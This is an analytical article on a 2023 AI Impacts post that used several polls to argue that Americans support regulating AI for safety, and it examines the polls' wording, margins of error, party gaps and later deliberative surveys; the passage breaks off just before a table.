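# "The public supports regulating AI for safety": the 2023 AI Impacts post, its polls and its argument

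## What the post says and where it came from

On 16 February 2023 AI Impacts, a small research group that studies the long-term effects of artificial intelligence, published a blog post titled *The public supports regulating AI for safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2023). Zach Stein-Perlman, then a research analyst there, gathered results from four polls of Americans' views on AI, chiefly a telephone survey that Monmouth University in New Jersey had released the day before. He concluded that Americans worry about AI and would support regulating it, and that public indifference is therefore not the main obstacle to a good government response. The post is a few hundred words long and consists mostly of poll results, with the conclusion stated in one sentence.

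### AI Impacts and its debate in early 2023

Katja Grace, who is still the group's lead researcher, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano started AI Impacts in 2014. AI Impacts says it grew out of an experiment in using structured argument to rank philanthropic causes. It writes for AI researchers, philanthropists who fund AI research, and policy-makers whose decisions may depend on what they expect AI to do. Its staff rose from two to seven during 2022, according to a year-end review (Stewart and Grace, 2022), and Stein-Perlman was one of the new hires. Recent funders included Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

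Opinion research was a large part of Stein-Perlman's work there. In 2022 he helped run a survey of 738 machine learning experts and wrote a review of surveys of the American public, so he already knew the earlier American surveys well when he came to Monmouth's poll. With Grace, Sandkühler and others, he later co-wrote *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which gathered predictions from 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. He has since left the group. In April 2024 he launched AI Lab Watch, which tracks what AI companies do about safety.

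The post appeared less than three months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, a release that Fox News (2023) called a game-changer for the technology. This timing matters for reading the polls because most people had only just begun to form a view of such products, and four in ten of Monmouth's respondents had not heard of them.

People worried about AI were also debating at the time whether the public could help. Grace had addressed the question in December 2022 in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an AI Impacts essay that urged people worried about extinction to consider ways of slowing the technology. She quoted the researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected regulation of research toward human-level AI to fail because everyone, including voters, likes scientific progress and the jobs and cures that come with it. She also described a common objection that only an intellectual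 elite could follow the case for AI risk, so persuading the masses was hopeless, and replied that this did not match her experience. Stein-Perlman did not mention the essay, but his poll figures are directly relevant to both objections.

### The text of the post

The post opens with four results from Monmouth. Among respondents, 9% expected AI to do more good than harm, while 41% expected more harm than good. Some 55% worried that AI could one day threaten humanity's existence, and 55% favored a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices. The poll also found that 60% had heard of products such as ChatGPT.

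Stein-Perlman then gave a line each to three older surveys. In a 2017 poll by the firm Morning Consult, 71% agreed that there should be national regulations on AI. A survey by GovAI, a research center on AI governance, found concern about privacy, surveillance and cyberattacks, though GovAI (2019) described its findings as "more suggestive than conclusive". A 2021 poll by Morning Consult for the Stevens Institute of Technology found concern about loss of privacy, misuse and job losses.

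The words "for safety" in the title are Stein-Perlman's interpretation of these answers. Monmouth's question came close to asking about safety, since the FDA exists largely to keep unsafe products off the market, but Morning Consult's 2017 statement gave no purpose for the regulations. At AI Impacts, "safety" usually meant preventing a catastrophe caused by very capable AI systems, while the worries in the older surveys were mostly about privacy, crime and employment. Someone who wants rules against surveillance counts as a supporter of regulation in these polls, even if they have no opinion about catastrophe.

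After the list, the post remarks that the surveys agree with what one hears from Uber drivers. This reads as half a joke, and it adds nothing to the evidence. Scott Keeter, the senior survey advisor at the Pew Research Center, writes in *Polling course overview* that interviews with whoever happens to be available can be interesting but are not a reliable way to learn what a diverse population thinks.

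In the post's only footnote, Stein-Perlman noted that Monmouth's respondents were more negative about AI than people in other surveys. He suggested that Monmouth's definition of AI was "relatively scary" or that the public had recently grown more pessimistic. Monmouth had told respondents that AI means machines carrying out decisions and thought processes similar to those of humans, sometimes described as "computers being able to think for themselves". Monmouth's own figures support the first explanation, at least on whether AI will do more good or harm. Monmouth had used the same definition in 2015 and got nearly the same answers, with 11% expecting more good and 42% more harm (Monmouth University Poll, 2023). Growing pessimism should have changed those answers, unless opinion had improved after 2015 and then fallen back. However, worry that AI threatens human existence did rise over the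 same eight years, so the second explanation remains possible.

### The argument and its missing premise

Stein-Perlman's reasoning, set out in order, runs as follows:

1. Americans worry about AI.
2. They would support regulating it.
3. So the main challenge in improving the government response is to help the relevant actors believe what is true, to give them good options and to help them act well, "not making people care enough about AI to act at all".

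The polls measure only the worry and support for regulation that people express when asked. The post's conclusion, however, ranks the obstacles to government action. That conclusion depends on the premise that the support people express to pollsters amounts to enough concern to make governments act, which Stein-Perlman neither stated nor argued for.

It could easily be false. Suppose 70% of a country's adults would tell a pollster they want stricter rules on some product, but hardly any of them would change a vote, call a representative or give money over it. A legislator who ignored the issue would lose nothing. The public's worry and support would both be real, but the rules might still fail to pass because people did not care enough. The political scientist V. O. Key Jr., whom Keeter quotes, counted as public opinion only those private views that a government thinks it wise to take into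 account. By that definition, a favorable poll answer becomes public opinion only once officials see some risk in ignoring it.

How much the gap hurts the argument depends on how one reads the words "at all". On a modest reading, Stein-Perlman meant that a public this worried will get some response from its government, and that the open question is whether the response will be any good. That is a weak claim and fairly easy to believe. On a more ambitious reading, he meant that further public concern would add little, and that people trying to improve policy should work on officials and their options instead. That claim needs evidence that the post does not contain. Calling something the main challenge means comparing it with other challenges, but Stein-Perlman gave figures only on public opinion. He offered nothing on how well informed officials were, what policies they had ready or who would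 lobby against those policies.

He also called public desire for safety and regulation "far from sufficient" for a good government response. He reported that 55% favored an FDA-style agency but did not endorse one, and he proposed no law or agency himself. Although he thought the public was already concerned, he wrote twice that "perhaps" work on public opinion could help. He thought there might be a chance to improve the beliefs and frames through which people make sense of AI, and that better opinion might allow better policy or better conduct by AI companies. AI Impacts (2023) listed the post in its first-quarter newsletter simply as a summary of survey results.

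### What a poll can and cannot measure

Judging the argument requires some knowledge of how pollsters find respondents and adjust their results. In a probability sample, the pollster picks people at random, for instance by dialing random telephone numbers, so that everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Monmouth polled 805 adults this way. An opt-in panel consists of people who volunteer to take surveys online, often for small rewards. Pollsters weight both kinds of sample, counting the answers of underrepresented groups more heavily until the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. Opt-in panels depend much more on this weighting to represent the population.

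Opt-in panels also attract people who answer carelessly or dishonestly. Pew once asked an opt-in sample whether they held a license to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of the adults under 30 said yes, though the entire US Navy makes up less than 0.2% of the adult population. Not all online surveys are opt-in. Pew, for example, now recruits people at random and has them answer on the web.

The margin of error is the range around a figure that allows for chance in who ended up in the sample. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give some answer, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 1,000 people and an even split, this is 3.1 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many interviews. Weighting makes the margin larger, because some respondents count for several people and others for a fraction of one. If weighting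 leaves 1,000 interviews only as precise as a simple random sample of 500, the effective sample size is 500 and the margin grows to 4.4 points. Monmouth's stated margin, which includes this kind of adjustment, was 5.7 points. Figures for subgroups such as Republicans or young adults are less certain than those for the full sample.

The margin of error covers only sampling error. Monmouth added the standard warning that question wording and practical difficulties can also distort a poll, and wording can matter far more than sampling. Keeter gives an example from 1994, when 55% of people in one poll agreed that military strength is the best way to ensure peace. In another poll at the same time, which offered good diplomacy as the alternative, only 36% chose military strength. Such wording effects tend to be largest when people have given a subject little thought, and many Americans had given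 little thought to AI in early 2023.

Even a perfectly worded question about a policy measures only support, the share of people who favor it when asked. It doesn't measure salience, which is how much the issue matters to them compared with other issues, for instance when they vote. One can change without the other. After the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, Pew found no dramatic change in how many Americans thought abortion should be legal. But the share of registered voters who called abortion very important to their vote rose from 43% in March to 56% in August. Over the next two years, every state ballot measure to add protections for abortion rights passed. This one case can't prove that higher salience caused these policy changes, since the court's ruling also created a reason to hold the votes. But it shows why a poll on support alone doesn't test the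 post's missing premise.

### The survey list and the follow-up

Stein-Perlman knew about most of these difficulties because he had been cataloguing them. In November 2022 he published AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that he updated as new polls came out. By 9 January 2024 it included 45 surveys, only about a quarter of which were older than Monmouth's January 2023 poll. A typical entry gives the date, method, number of responses and main results, and marks questions that respondents answered only after reading arguments. He also flagged pollsters that might have an agenda, such as the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favors caution. He kept a companion page for surveys from other countries.

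The list includes results favorable to AI that the post leaves out. In a 2017 mail survey by Northeastern University and Gallup, 79% of respondents said AI was already having a positive effect on life, and 74% expected a positive effect over the next ten years. The post's claim that worry "echoes other surveys" is true of the surveys it names, but it names only a selection.

His notes on the list are more cautious than the post. He wrote that small differences in phrasing or context seemed to change answers. For example, half of Morning Consult's respondents in 2017 agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat, while GovAI's respondents a year later ranked it near the bottom of 15 global risks. He suggested that some people say AI will have enormous consequences when a question prompts them to, but don't let that view affect their other answers. In an older part of the notes,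 he wrote that AI was "not yet a public-sphere issue". That is in some tension with the conclusion that making people care is not the main problem, though it is consistent with the modest reading of the post.

He returned to the subject seven months later in AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), which drew on about 28 surveys from that year alone. Support for regulation was still high, but he added that answers about extinction were very sensitive to framing and that fewer than 1% of people named AI as the most important political issue.

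Two points in the original argument remain in dispute: whether public support would hold if the questions were worded differently and people heard a real argument against regulation, and whether Stein-Perlman was right that public concern was not the main thing AI policy lacked.

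## The four polls the post relies on

Both disputes depend on what people were asked, and the post's short summaries leave most of that out. The four polls span almost six years and differ in method. Stein-Perlman cited only two of them as evidence that people want regulation.

| Poll | When | Sample and method | What the post cites it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult | Released 11 April 2017 | 2,200 adults, online | Support for national regulations |
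| GovAI | 6–14 June 2018 | 2,000 adults, online | Concern about privacy, surveillance and cyberattacks |
| Stevens / Morning Consult | 8–10 September 2021 | 2,200 adults, online | Concern about loss of privacy, misuse and job losses |
| Monmouth | 26–30 January 2023 | 805 adults, by telephone | Worry about AI and support for an FDA-style agency |

### Support for regulation

The Monmouth University Polling Institute asked whether people would "favor or oppose having a federal agency regulate the use of artificial intelligence" much as the FDA regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices. It found 55% in favor and 41% opposed, while 4% said they didn't know. This is the post's best evidence for the claim in its title, because the interviewers named a familiar kind of institution and offered opposition as plainly as support. Several later pollsters have reused the comparison with the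 FDA.

Support varied widely by party and age. The agency was favored by 70% of Democrats, 56% of independents and 36% of Republicans. The age gap was nearly as large, with support at 76% among adults under 35 and about 47% among older adults. The figure for older adults is calculated from overall support and young adults' 28% share of the weighted sample.

The order of the questions may have raised the overall figure. Respondents had just said how likely students were to cheat with ChatGPT. They had then judged six uses of AI, in rotating order, including armed drones that decide which buildings to attack and machines that make safety decisions at nuclear power plants. Most called both of these bad ideas. They also rejected a robotic nurse that decides when to give medicine, which is close to what the FDA regulates, though 75% liked the idea of machines doing risky jobs such as coal mining.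 Thinking about armed drones probably makes people more likely to want a regulator. But Monmouth asked everyone these questions before the one on regulation, so its data can't show whether the order had an effect or how large it was.

In 2017, Morning Consult found a larger majority for a vaguer proposal. According to AI Impacts' survey list, 71% agreed that there should be national regulations on AI and 14% disagreed. Scherer (2017), in *Poll Shows Strong Support for AI Regulation Though Respondents Admit Limited Knowledge*, reported that 37% supported such regulations strongly and only 4% opposed them strongly. Support varied little with income or education. But 21% of respondents had heard nothing at all about AI and another 27% had heard "not much". Since only 29% of the sample did not endorse regulation, at least 19% must have supported it despite having heard little or nothing about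 AI. Scherer judged the support broad but not especially deep.

In that poll, Republicans (74%) and Democrats (73%) were almost equally supportive. In Monmouth's poll six years later, support was nearly the same among Democrats but half as high among Republicans. The different wording is an obvious possible explanation, since someone can want "national regulations" without wanting a new federal agency. Political changes over those six years could also have contributed, and which mattered more can't be determined from these figures alone.

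The other two surveys contain questions that could be mistaken for evidence on regulation. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that 82% of respondents to GovAI's survey agreed that AI, robots or both "require careful management", while 6% disagreed. They took the statement from a European Union survey and showed each respondent one of three versions, which mentioned AI, robots or both. Responses didn't differ detectably between versions. The statement doesn't specify who should do the managing, so a technology executive who opposed every AI bill in Congress could agree with it. In the same survey, only 26% had at least a fair amount of confidence in the federal government to manage AI in the public's interest, compared with 41% for technology companies.

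Morning Consult's *A Perspective of Americans’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the poll for the Stevens Institute, included a question about how well AI was regulated at the time. 37% said it was well regulated, 37% said it was not, and 26% had no opinion. A person who thinks AI is badly regulated may want more rules, fewer rules or different ones. It is also hard to know what those who said AI was well regulated had in mind, since the United States had no general law on AI in 2021. Stein-Perlman was right not to use this question.

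### How precise the Monmouth figures are

Monmouth reported a margin of error of 5.7 points, and Morning Consult reported 2 points for the Stevens poll. Much of the gap comes from how the two firms calculated it. Two points is what the formula for a simple random sample gives for 2,200 people, with no allowance for weighting. Monmouth's figure includes that allowance, and without it the same formula would have given 3.5 points.

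Working backward from that margin gives the effective sample size:

*n* = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.057² ≈ 296

So Monmouth's 805 interviews were about as precise as a simple random sample of 296 people. The ratio of the two numbers, called the design effect, is about 2.7. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a recent survey on the same subject, reports a lower design effect of 1.68 for 1,330 adults.

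With 296 effective interviews, the 95% range for support is roughly 49% to 61%. The poll therefore falls just short of showing that a majority of all Americans favored the agency. It is on firmer ground in showing that supporters outnumbered opponents. The lead was 14 points, and a lead has a larger margin than a single percentage because someone who switches sides changes it twice, once by leaving one side and once by joining the other. If *a* is the share in favor and *b* the share opposed, the margin on the lead is:

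1.96 × √((*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²)/*n*) = 1.96 × √((0.55 + 0.41 − 0.14²)/296) ≈ 0.11

The range for the lead is therefore about 3 to 25 points, so the lead could be narrow or very large.

Subgroup figures are even less precise. If weighting reduced each group's precision by the same proportion, Monmouth's figure for Republicans is about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 80 people, with a margin of error of 10 or 11 points. The 34-point gap between the parties is much too large to be chance, but the exact level of Republican support is uncertain. In Morning Consult's 2017 poll, supporters led by 57 points, a lead that would remain clear after any reasonable allowance for weighting. The main doubt about that result is what people understood by "regulations".

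### How worried people were

Monmouth asked how worried people were that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and 25% were very worried and 30% somewhat worried. Stein-Perlman added these together and wrote that 55% "say AI could eventually pose an existential threat". But people can be somewhat worried about an outcome they consider very unlikely, or think it possible without worrying about it, so the figure isn't the share of Americans who believe AI might cause human extinction. AI Impacts' survey list reports the result correctly, as 55% worried and 44% not worried.

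The increase since 2015 is too large to be sampling error. For the Monmouth University Polling Institute's *The Good and Mostly Bad of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), interviewers asked 1,005 adults the same question, and 44% were very or somewhat worried. The stated margin of error, 3.1 points, did not account for weighting. If weighting reduced precision as much in 2015 as it did in 2023, the 2015 margin would be about 5.1 points. The margin on the change between the polls would then be √(5.7² + 5.1²), or just under 8 points, and the rise was 11 points. Most of the rise was in the share who were very worried, which went from 16% to 25%. The share who were not at all worried fell from 27% to 16%.

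Besides chance, changes in the poll could produce such a rise. Monmouth reached most of its 2015 respondents on landlines and most of its 2023 respondents on cell phones. This probably matters little, because the questions about jobs, quality of life and overall good or harm, which came near the start of the AI questions in both polls, gave almost the same results in both years. The extinction question came later, and in 2023 it followed new questions about ChatGPT, cheating, AI-written news, facial recognition and, immediately before it, a proposed FDA-style agency for AI. Asking whether AI needs the kind of oversight that drugs get may itself suggest that AI is dangerous. Some of the 11-point rise may therefore come from the questionnaire. News about AI is a natural explanation for the rest, though in 2023 people who had heard a lot about recent developments were about as worried as those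 who had heard little or nothing.

The post also selectively reports answers on whether AI would do more good or harm. It says that 9% expected more good and 41% expected more harm, but omits the most common answer, given by 46%, that AI would do about equal amounts of each. So 55% expected at least as much good as harm. The question was about a hypothetical future, beginning with "If computer scientists really were able to develop computers with artificial intelligence". Another firm, Cambridge Reports, had asked it in 1987, when 39% expected more harm and 20% more good. The share expecting more harm has hardly changed since then, so the 41% is weak evidence of alarm about the products of 2023.

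Answers to other questions were more favorable to AI. In the Stevens Institute of Technology's *Stevens TechPulse Report*, 48% thought the positives of greater AI adoption in everyday life outweighed the negatives, and 29% thought the reverse. The report's headline included that result alongside fears about democracy and loss of control. In 2017, Morning Consult's respondents had split almost evenly on whether AI was safe (41%) or unsafe (38%), and 51% supported AI research while 32% opposed it. The same people could evidently worry about AI and want rules for it while still wanting more of it, so these results don't contradict support for regulation. But they do make Stein-Perlman's statement that "Americans are worried about AI safety" an incomplete description of opinion at the time.

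### What "safety" meant to respondents

None of these pollsters asked supporters of regulation what they wanted it to prevent. Hagemann (2017), who opposed new rules for AI, raised this problem in *The Creeping Hysteria Over Artificial Intelligence* within days of Morning Consult's first poll. Hagemann guessed that fears about autonomous vehicles, privacy and lost jobs explained the 71%, but added that it would be useful to know what was really driving people's concerns.

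The survey by the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) comes closest to an answer. According to GovAI, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and kept 2,000, chosen to match a census-based sample by gender, age, race and education. Zhang and Dafoe described 13 "governance challenges", problems AI might cause that governments and companies might have to manage. Each respondent saw five, picked at random and shown in random order. For each one, respondents estimated how likely it was to affect large numbers of people within ten years, in the United States and around the world. They also rated how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage it carefully, from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important).

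This design kept the questionnaire short and used the same wording for every problem, so the answers are comparable. But it also meant a smaller sample for each item, about 770 people on average. Respondents didn't rank the problems against each other, so the ranking comes from comparing average scores between overlapping groups of people.

Respondents rated data privacy, cyberattacks, surveillance and digital manipulation, such as fake content online, as the problems most likely to affect large numbers of people. Value alignment, meaning AI systems that act against the values of their users, scored about 7 points lower, roughly level with self-driving cars, biased hiring and unemployment. Critical system failures, described as accidents in military or infrastructure systems that kill at least 10% of humanity, scored about 5 points below value alignment. These last two problems, value alignment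 and critical system failures, are the closest to what AI Impacts meant by safety.

The 13 problems differed much less in rated importance than in rated likelihood. All of them averaged between "somewhat important" and "very important", so the remark in AI Impacts' survey list that alignment and system failures were "not seen as priorities" is a little strong. Even so, respondents rated an accident that kills a tenth of humanity as slightly less important than misaligned systems, whose description mentioned only harm to individual users. Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that people discounted the catastrophe because they considered it improbable. That seems a better explanation than indifference.

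Some findings do support a reading of "safety" closer to Stein-Perlman's. When GovAI asked about machines that could do almost all economically relevant work better than the typical person, 34% expected the result to be bad for humanity, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible extinction. Only 26% expected it to be good. In the Stevens poll, 67% were concerned about AI becoming uncontrollable, nearly as many as the 74% concerned about loss of privacy. The post's summary of that poll mentions privacy, misuse and jobs but leaves out the fear of losing control, which is some of the better evidence for Stein-Perlman's title. That evidence is somewhat weaker than the 67% suggests, because Morning Consult introduced each item as a potential negative consequence of AI and asked how concerning it was, and majorities were concerned about 16 of the 18 items.

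In Monmouth's poll, however, adults under 35 were the most likely to favor an FDA-style agency and the least likely to worry about human extinction (46%, compared with 61% of those aged 55 and over). If fear of extinction were the main reason people supported the agency, one would expect the older group to favor it more. This comparison can't show why individuals supported the agency, because the most worried people within each age group may also have been the most supportive. But it suggests that something else, perhaps young adults' greater general comfort with federal regulation, accounted for much of the support.

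### How far the title is earned

The claim that the public "supports regulating AI" holds up, and two polls support it. One shows a very large lead for regulation in general, and the other shows a smaller, less certain lead for a specific kind of agency. "More Americans support it than oppose it" would have been a safer description of support for the agency, given the margin of error and the opposition of most Republicans.

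The words "for safety" are fair only if safety includes stolen data, surveillance and lost jobs as well as catastrophe. The polls show plenty of concern about safety in this broad sense, and that concern plausibly contributed to the support for rules, although nobody had tested the link. In the narrower sense common at AI Impacts, the polls don't fully support the title. Congress could have cited the same polls to justify passing a strict privacy law for AI and nothing else.

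## Whether the support survives new wording and opposing arguments

One reason to suspect that the support in these polls would not last is that nearly half of the respondents to Morning Consult's first poll knew little or nothing about AI. Days after that poll, in 2017, Scherer argued that their support could therefore be "highly volatile", rising or falling with whether people came to see AI as a convenience or as a threat to their lives and jobs. He also thought that too few people strongly favored regulation for AI to become a campaign issue anytime soon. He guessed that people who knew the technology better were less keen on regulating it, but the published results didn't let him check.

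A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post gave the other reason, arguing that polled support should be treated as a maximum. Support starts to waver once politicians debate a policy, the commenter said, and nobody had yet made a serious case against this one. Spending polls can show a similar effect, where a majority may favor a program until the question mentions the taxes that would pay for it.

If Scherer was right, support should vary widely between polls and over the years. If the reader was right, it should fall when respondents hear arguments against regulation.

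### The agency question in four polls

By mid-April 2023, three more pollsters had asked Americans about a federal agency for AI. The survey list kept by AI Impacts gives the results from Public First and Data for Progress. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) gives the results from the think tank Rethink Priorities.

| Pollster (2023) | Proposal | For | Against | Neither | For, among those who took a side |
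|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, January | An agency regulating AI much as the FDA regulates drugs | 55% | 41% | 4% | 57% |
| Public First, March | A new FDA-style agency for new AI models | 50% | 23% | 27% | 68% |
| Data for Progress, March | A dedicated federal agency for AI | 62% | 27% | 11% | 70% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | Regulation by a federal agency, much as the FDA regulates drugs | 70% | 21% | 9% | 77% |

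Support ranged from 50% to 70%, and its lead over opposition ranged from 14 to 49 points. Part of this spread comes from people who took no side. Public First found the lowest support, but it also found far fewer opponents than Monmouth did.

The 15-point difference between Monmouth and Rethink Priorities is too large to be chance, since its margin of error is only about 6 or 7 points. Wording probably explains little of it, because Elsey and Moss kept very close to Monmouth's question. Monmouth interviewed people by telephone and Rethink Priorities surveyed them online, which may have mattered. An open letter calling for a pause on some AI research was in the news between the two polls and may also have had an effect. Monmouth's earlier questions about armed drones are a poor explanation, since they should have raised support for a regulator, and Monmouth found less support than Rethink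 Priorities did.

AI Impacts warns that all three later pollsters may have an agenda, and that Data for Progress and Rethink Priorities may decide whether to release a survey after seeing its results. But that same April, Ipsos, a large commercial pollster, found 69% in favor of an oversight body for AI and 18% against. Respondents also didn't approve of every restriction they were asked about. In Public First's poll, 48% called a ban on new AI research a bad idea and 24% a good one, and opinion split almost evenly on taxing the use of AI models.

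### Answers that depend on the question

People's judgments about AI itself vary much more. In Monmouth's poll, 9% expected AI to do more good than harm. Less than three months later, 48% did in a Rethink Priorities poll, which used a question modeled on Monmouth's. Elsey and Moss, like Stein-Perlman, point to Monmouth's definition of AI, which may have made people imagine hostile machines. Their own question also offered more gradations of good and harm, so people who leaned only slightly one way didn't have to choose the middle option. That could explain why the share expecting equal amounts of each fell from 46% to 19%, but it doesn't obviously explain why the share expecting more harm also fell, from 41% to 31%. In an April 2025 Quinnipiac University poll, cited in the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 44% expected more harm and 38%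 more good.

Yet the Rethink Priorities sample was both more optimistic about AI than Monmouth's, the other 2023 sample, and more supportive of an agency. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 48% of respondents expected more good than harm and 70% wanted federal regulation, so at least 18% must have held both views. Even if Monmouth's wording exaggerated the public's pessimism, that doesn't mean support for regulation was exaggerated too.

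Estimates of extinction risk are the least stable of all. In March 2023 Public First asked how likely advanced AI was to drive humanity extinct within a hundred years, and the median answer was 1%. In June Rethink Priorities asked about the period up to 2100 and got a median of 15%, although that period is shorter and should have produced a lower number. Public First offered six options, of which 1% was the third lowest, so it may have looked like a moderate choice.

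In his September 2023 review for AI Impacts, Stein-Perlman called the results on extinction "striking but misleading". He argued that people's true estimates of the risk from AI, if they had any, must be much lower than 15%, because they saw several other risks as bigger. This argument isn't conclusive, since someone could put AI at 15% and nuclear war at 30%, but the more risks people see as bigger, the stronger it gets. In Rethink Priorities' April poll, fewer people picked AI as the most likely cause of extinction than picked nuclear war, climate change, an asteroid or a pandemic. Anyone who gave AI 15% and each of those four at least as much would put the total at 75% or more, which is implausibly bleak for a typical respondent. Elsey and Moss also worried that questions on such an unfamiliar subject may produce "pseudo-opinions" rather than attitudes people really hold. Stein-Perlman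 did not call the results on regulation misleading.

Support for a particular policy can also change sharply with the alternative on offer. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, the pro-caution advocacy group, polled 1,007 likely voters from online opt-in panels. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 63% chose a temporary ban on building more powerful AI when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% did when the alternative was a set of required safety measures. A campaigner could truthfully quote either figure as public support for a ban. Support for banning new data centers in the respondent's community fell from 57% to 38% after a similar change in the alternative.

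The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) presents a broader test of wording in the same poll as evidence that support is firm. Support for federal oversight ranges from 59% to 78% over eight versions of the question. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the eight questions differ in substance as well as wording. For example, one is about testing AI models for national security risks, and another about whether companies or the government should lead on safety standards. The 78% comes from a lopsided choice between guardrails against bioweapons and no regulation of AI models. The Institute also mentions split-sample experiments, in which random groups of respondents see different versions of a question, but its published results show no separate groups for these eight. If the same people answered all eight in a row, some may have been trying to stay consistent.

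Whenever these pollsters asked people to choose between federal oversight of AI and little or no oversight, more people chose federal oversight. However, the share in favor of a measure can move by 20 points or more, and any single figure for perceived extinction risk means very little.

### What people favor after hearing both sides

Most of the 2023 questions presented no opposing case, so they can't settle whether polled support is a maximum. Better evidence comes from the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland. It runs public consultation surveys, in which respondents read a briefing and arguments for and against a proposal before they answer. Experts from each side of the debate review the text beforehand. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out the full questionnaire for a survey of 1,202 adults, drawn from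 opt-in panels in July and August 2025. For its main proposal the survey worked like this:

1. Respondents read what AI programs can do, what benefits they bring and what worries people about them. The briefing mentioned that some experts fear uncontrollable AI and that others think this fear exaggerated.
2. They read about two approaches to regulation. The government can act after a product has done harm, or it can require tests beforehand, as it does with new drugs.
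3. They read the proposal. It covered new AI programs that make decisions with significant effects on people, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical coverage. The government or an approved third party would test each program for legal compliance, security and bias, and a program that failed could not go into general use.
4. They read five arguments for the proposal and five against, in alternation, and rated how convincing each one was.
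5. They read the proposal again, rated its acceptability from 0 to 10, and said whether they favored or opposed it.

At the end, 79% favored the tests and 20% opposed them. Support was 84% among Republicans, 81% among Democrats and 63% among independents. Between 59% and 69% of respondents found each argument against the tests at least somewhat convincing, and the most effective was that federal officials would build their own political bias into the tests. The arguments in favor did better, at 77% to 84%, and on average about twice as many people found them very convincing.

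Some of this support was lukewarm. Only 70% rated the proposal above 5, the point marked "just tolerable", so at least 9 of the 79 percentage points of support came from people who found it tolerable at best.

The results also count against Scherer's guess that familiarity with AI lowers support. The tests were favored by 93% of people with postgraduate degrees and 75% of those with a high school education or less. Independents had heard less about AI than either party's supporters and were the least favorable to the tests. Neither comparison measures knowledge of AI directly.

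The program had put the same proposal to 3,610 registered voters in February 2024, and 81% were in favor (Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The total barely changed, but Republican support rose from 76% to 84% while Democratic support fell from 88% to 81%. Opinion shifted the same way on two other proposals, government audits of AI programs already in use and disclosure of how companies trained them. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president between the two surveys, so some respondents may have been reacting to who would run the tests. *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) notes that the White House had also just recommended against regulating AI. There is no sign that this reduced Republican support.

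These surveys are good evidence that support does not vanish as soon as people hear a counterargument, but they are a gentler test than a real campaign. The program didn't ask for opinions before presenting the arguments, so the results can't show how many people changed their minds. It always presented an argument in favor first. Several of the arguments in favor described actual harm, such as software that wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud, while those against were mostly abstract. Respondents also read each argument only once and weren't told which politicians were behind it, whereas a real campaign repeats its message for months and tells partisans which side their leaders are on.

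Most of the proposals also have little to do with the dangers that AI Impacts worries about most. Checking lending software for bias would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe caused by a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems). The 2024 survey did include one proposal aimed at such dangers, for an international agency to inspect large-scale AI projects and make sure people could always shut them down. After hearing the case for and against, 77% wanted the United States to work toward it, including 71% of Republicans. In the same survey, 74% favored a new federal agency for AI, including 68% of Republicans. That is nearly double the Republican support in Monmouth's poll, though this agency would have monitored AI and enforced rules rather than approving products as the FDA does.

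Stanford University researchers used a more demanding method in October 2025. In a deliberative poll, participants study briefing materials and then discuss the subject with each other. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* compared 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado with control groups of 273 and 67. The control groups help to separate the effect of deliberation from the effect of the news. The national groups are small, so a difference of up to about 9 points between them could be chance. Participants discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about work, housing and health care, so this study too concerns a different kind of AI from frontier models.

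### Sponsored polls on state laws

Sponsors can get seemingly contradictory results by choosing what to ask. The clearest example is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The technology industry group TechNet commissioned Morning Consult to poll 2,065 registered voters in June 2025, and 76% preferred a single national policy on AI development (*National AI Attitudes Survey*, 2025). A year later the AI Policy Institute found that only 16% would bar states from regulating AI.

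The difference between the two results comes mostly from the questions. TechNet offered a choice between one national policy and 50 separate state policies, with no option for undecided people. It didn't say what the national policy would contain, so someone who wanted very strict federal rules would have picked the same answer as someone who wanted almost none. The AI Policy Institute offered a middle option, under which states could regulate until Congress passed a law, and 50% chose it. Adding the 16% gives 66% who seem willing to have federal law eventually replace state rules, which is close to TechNet's result. Another 20% wanted states to set their own rules.

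TechNet's poll also contains a small test of persuasion. It asked about support for a national policy twice, and in between respondents answered a series of questions about fragmented state laws, struggling startups and competition with China. Most of those questions favored a national policy. Support rose only from 71% to 76%.

A third sponsor, the Institute for Family Studies, used wording less favorable to preemption. With the pollster YouGov, it asked in November 2025 about using a military spending bill to pass a measure that "would block states from regulating artificial intelligence". According to its *Poll*, 57% were opposed and 19% in favor, and even Trump voters were opposed by 43% to 25%. People might object to using a defense bill this way without objecting to national rules, so the result probably overstates opposition to preemption in general. But it does suggest that many people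 who would accept a federal standard do not want Congress to remove state rules without replacing them, which TechNet never asked about.

### Party gaps since 2023

Voice of the People, a nonprofit that promotes public consultation, has collected results by party from standard polls on AI regulation. The table adds one result from the AI Policy Institute's 2026 poll.

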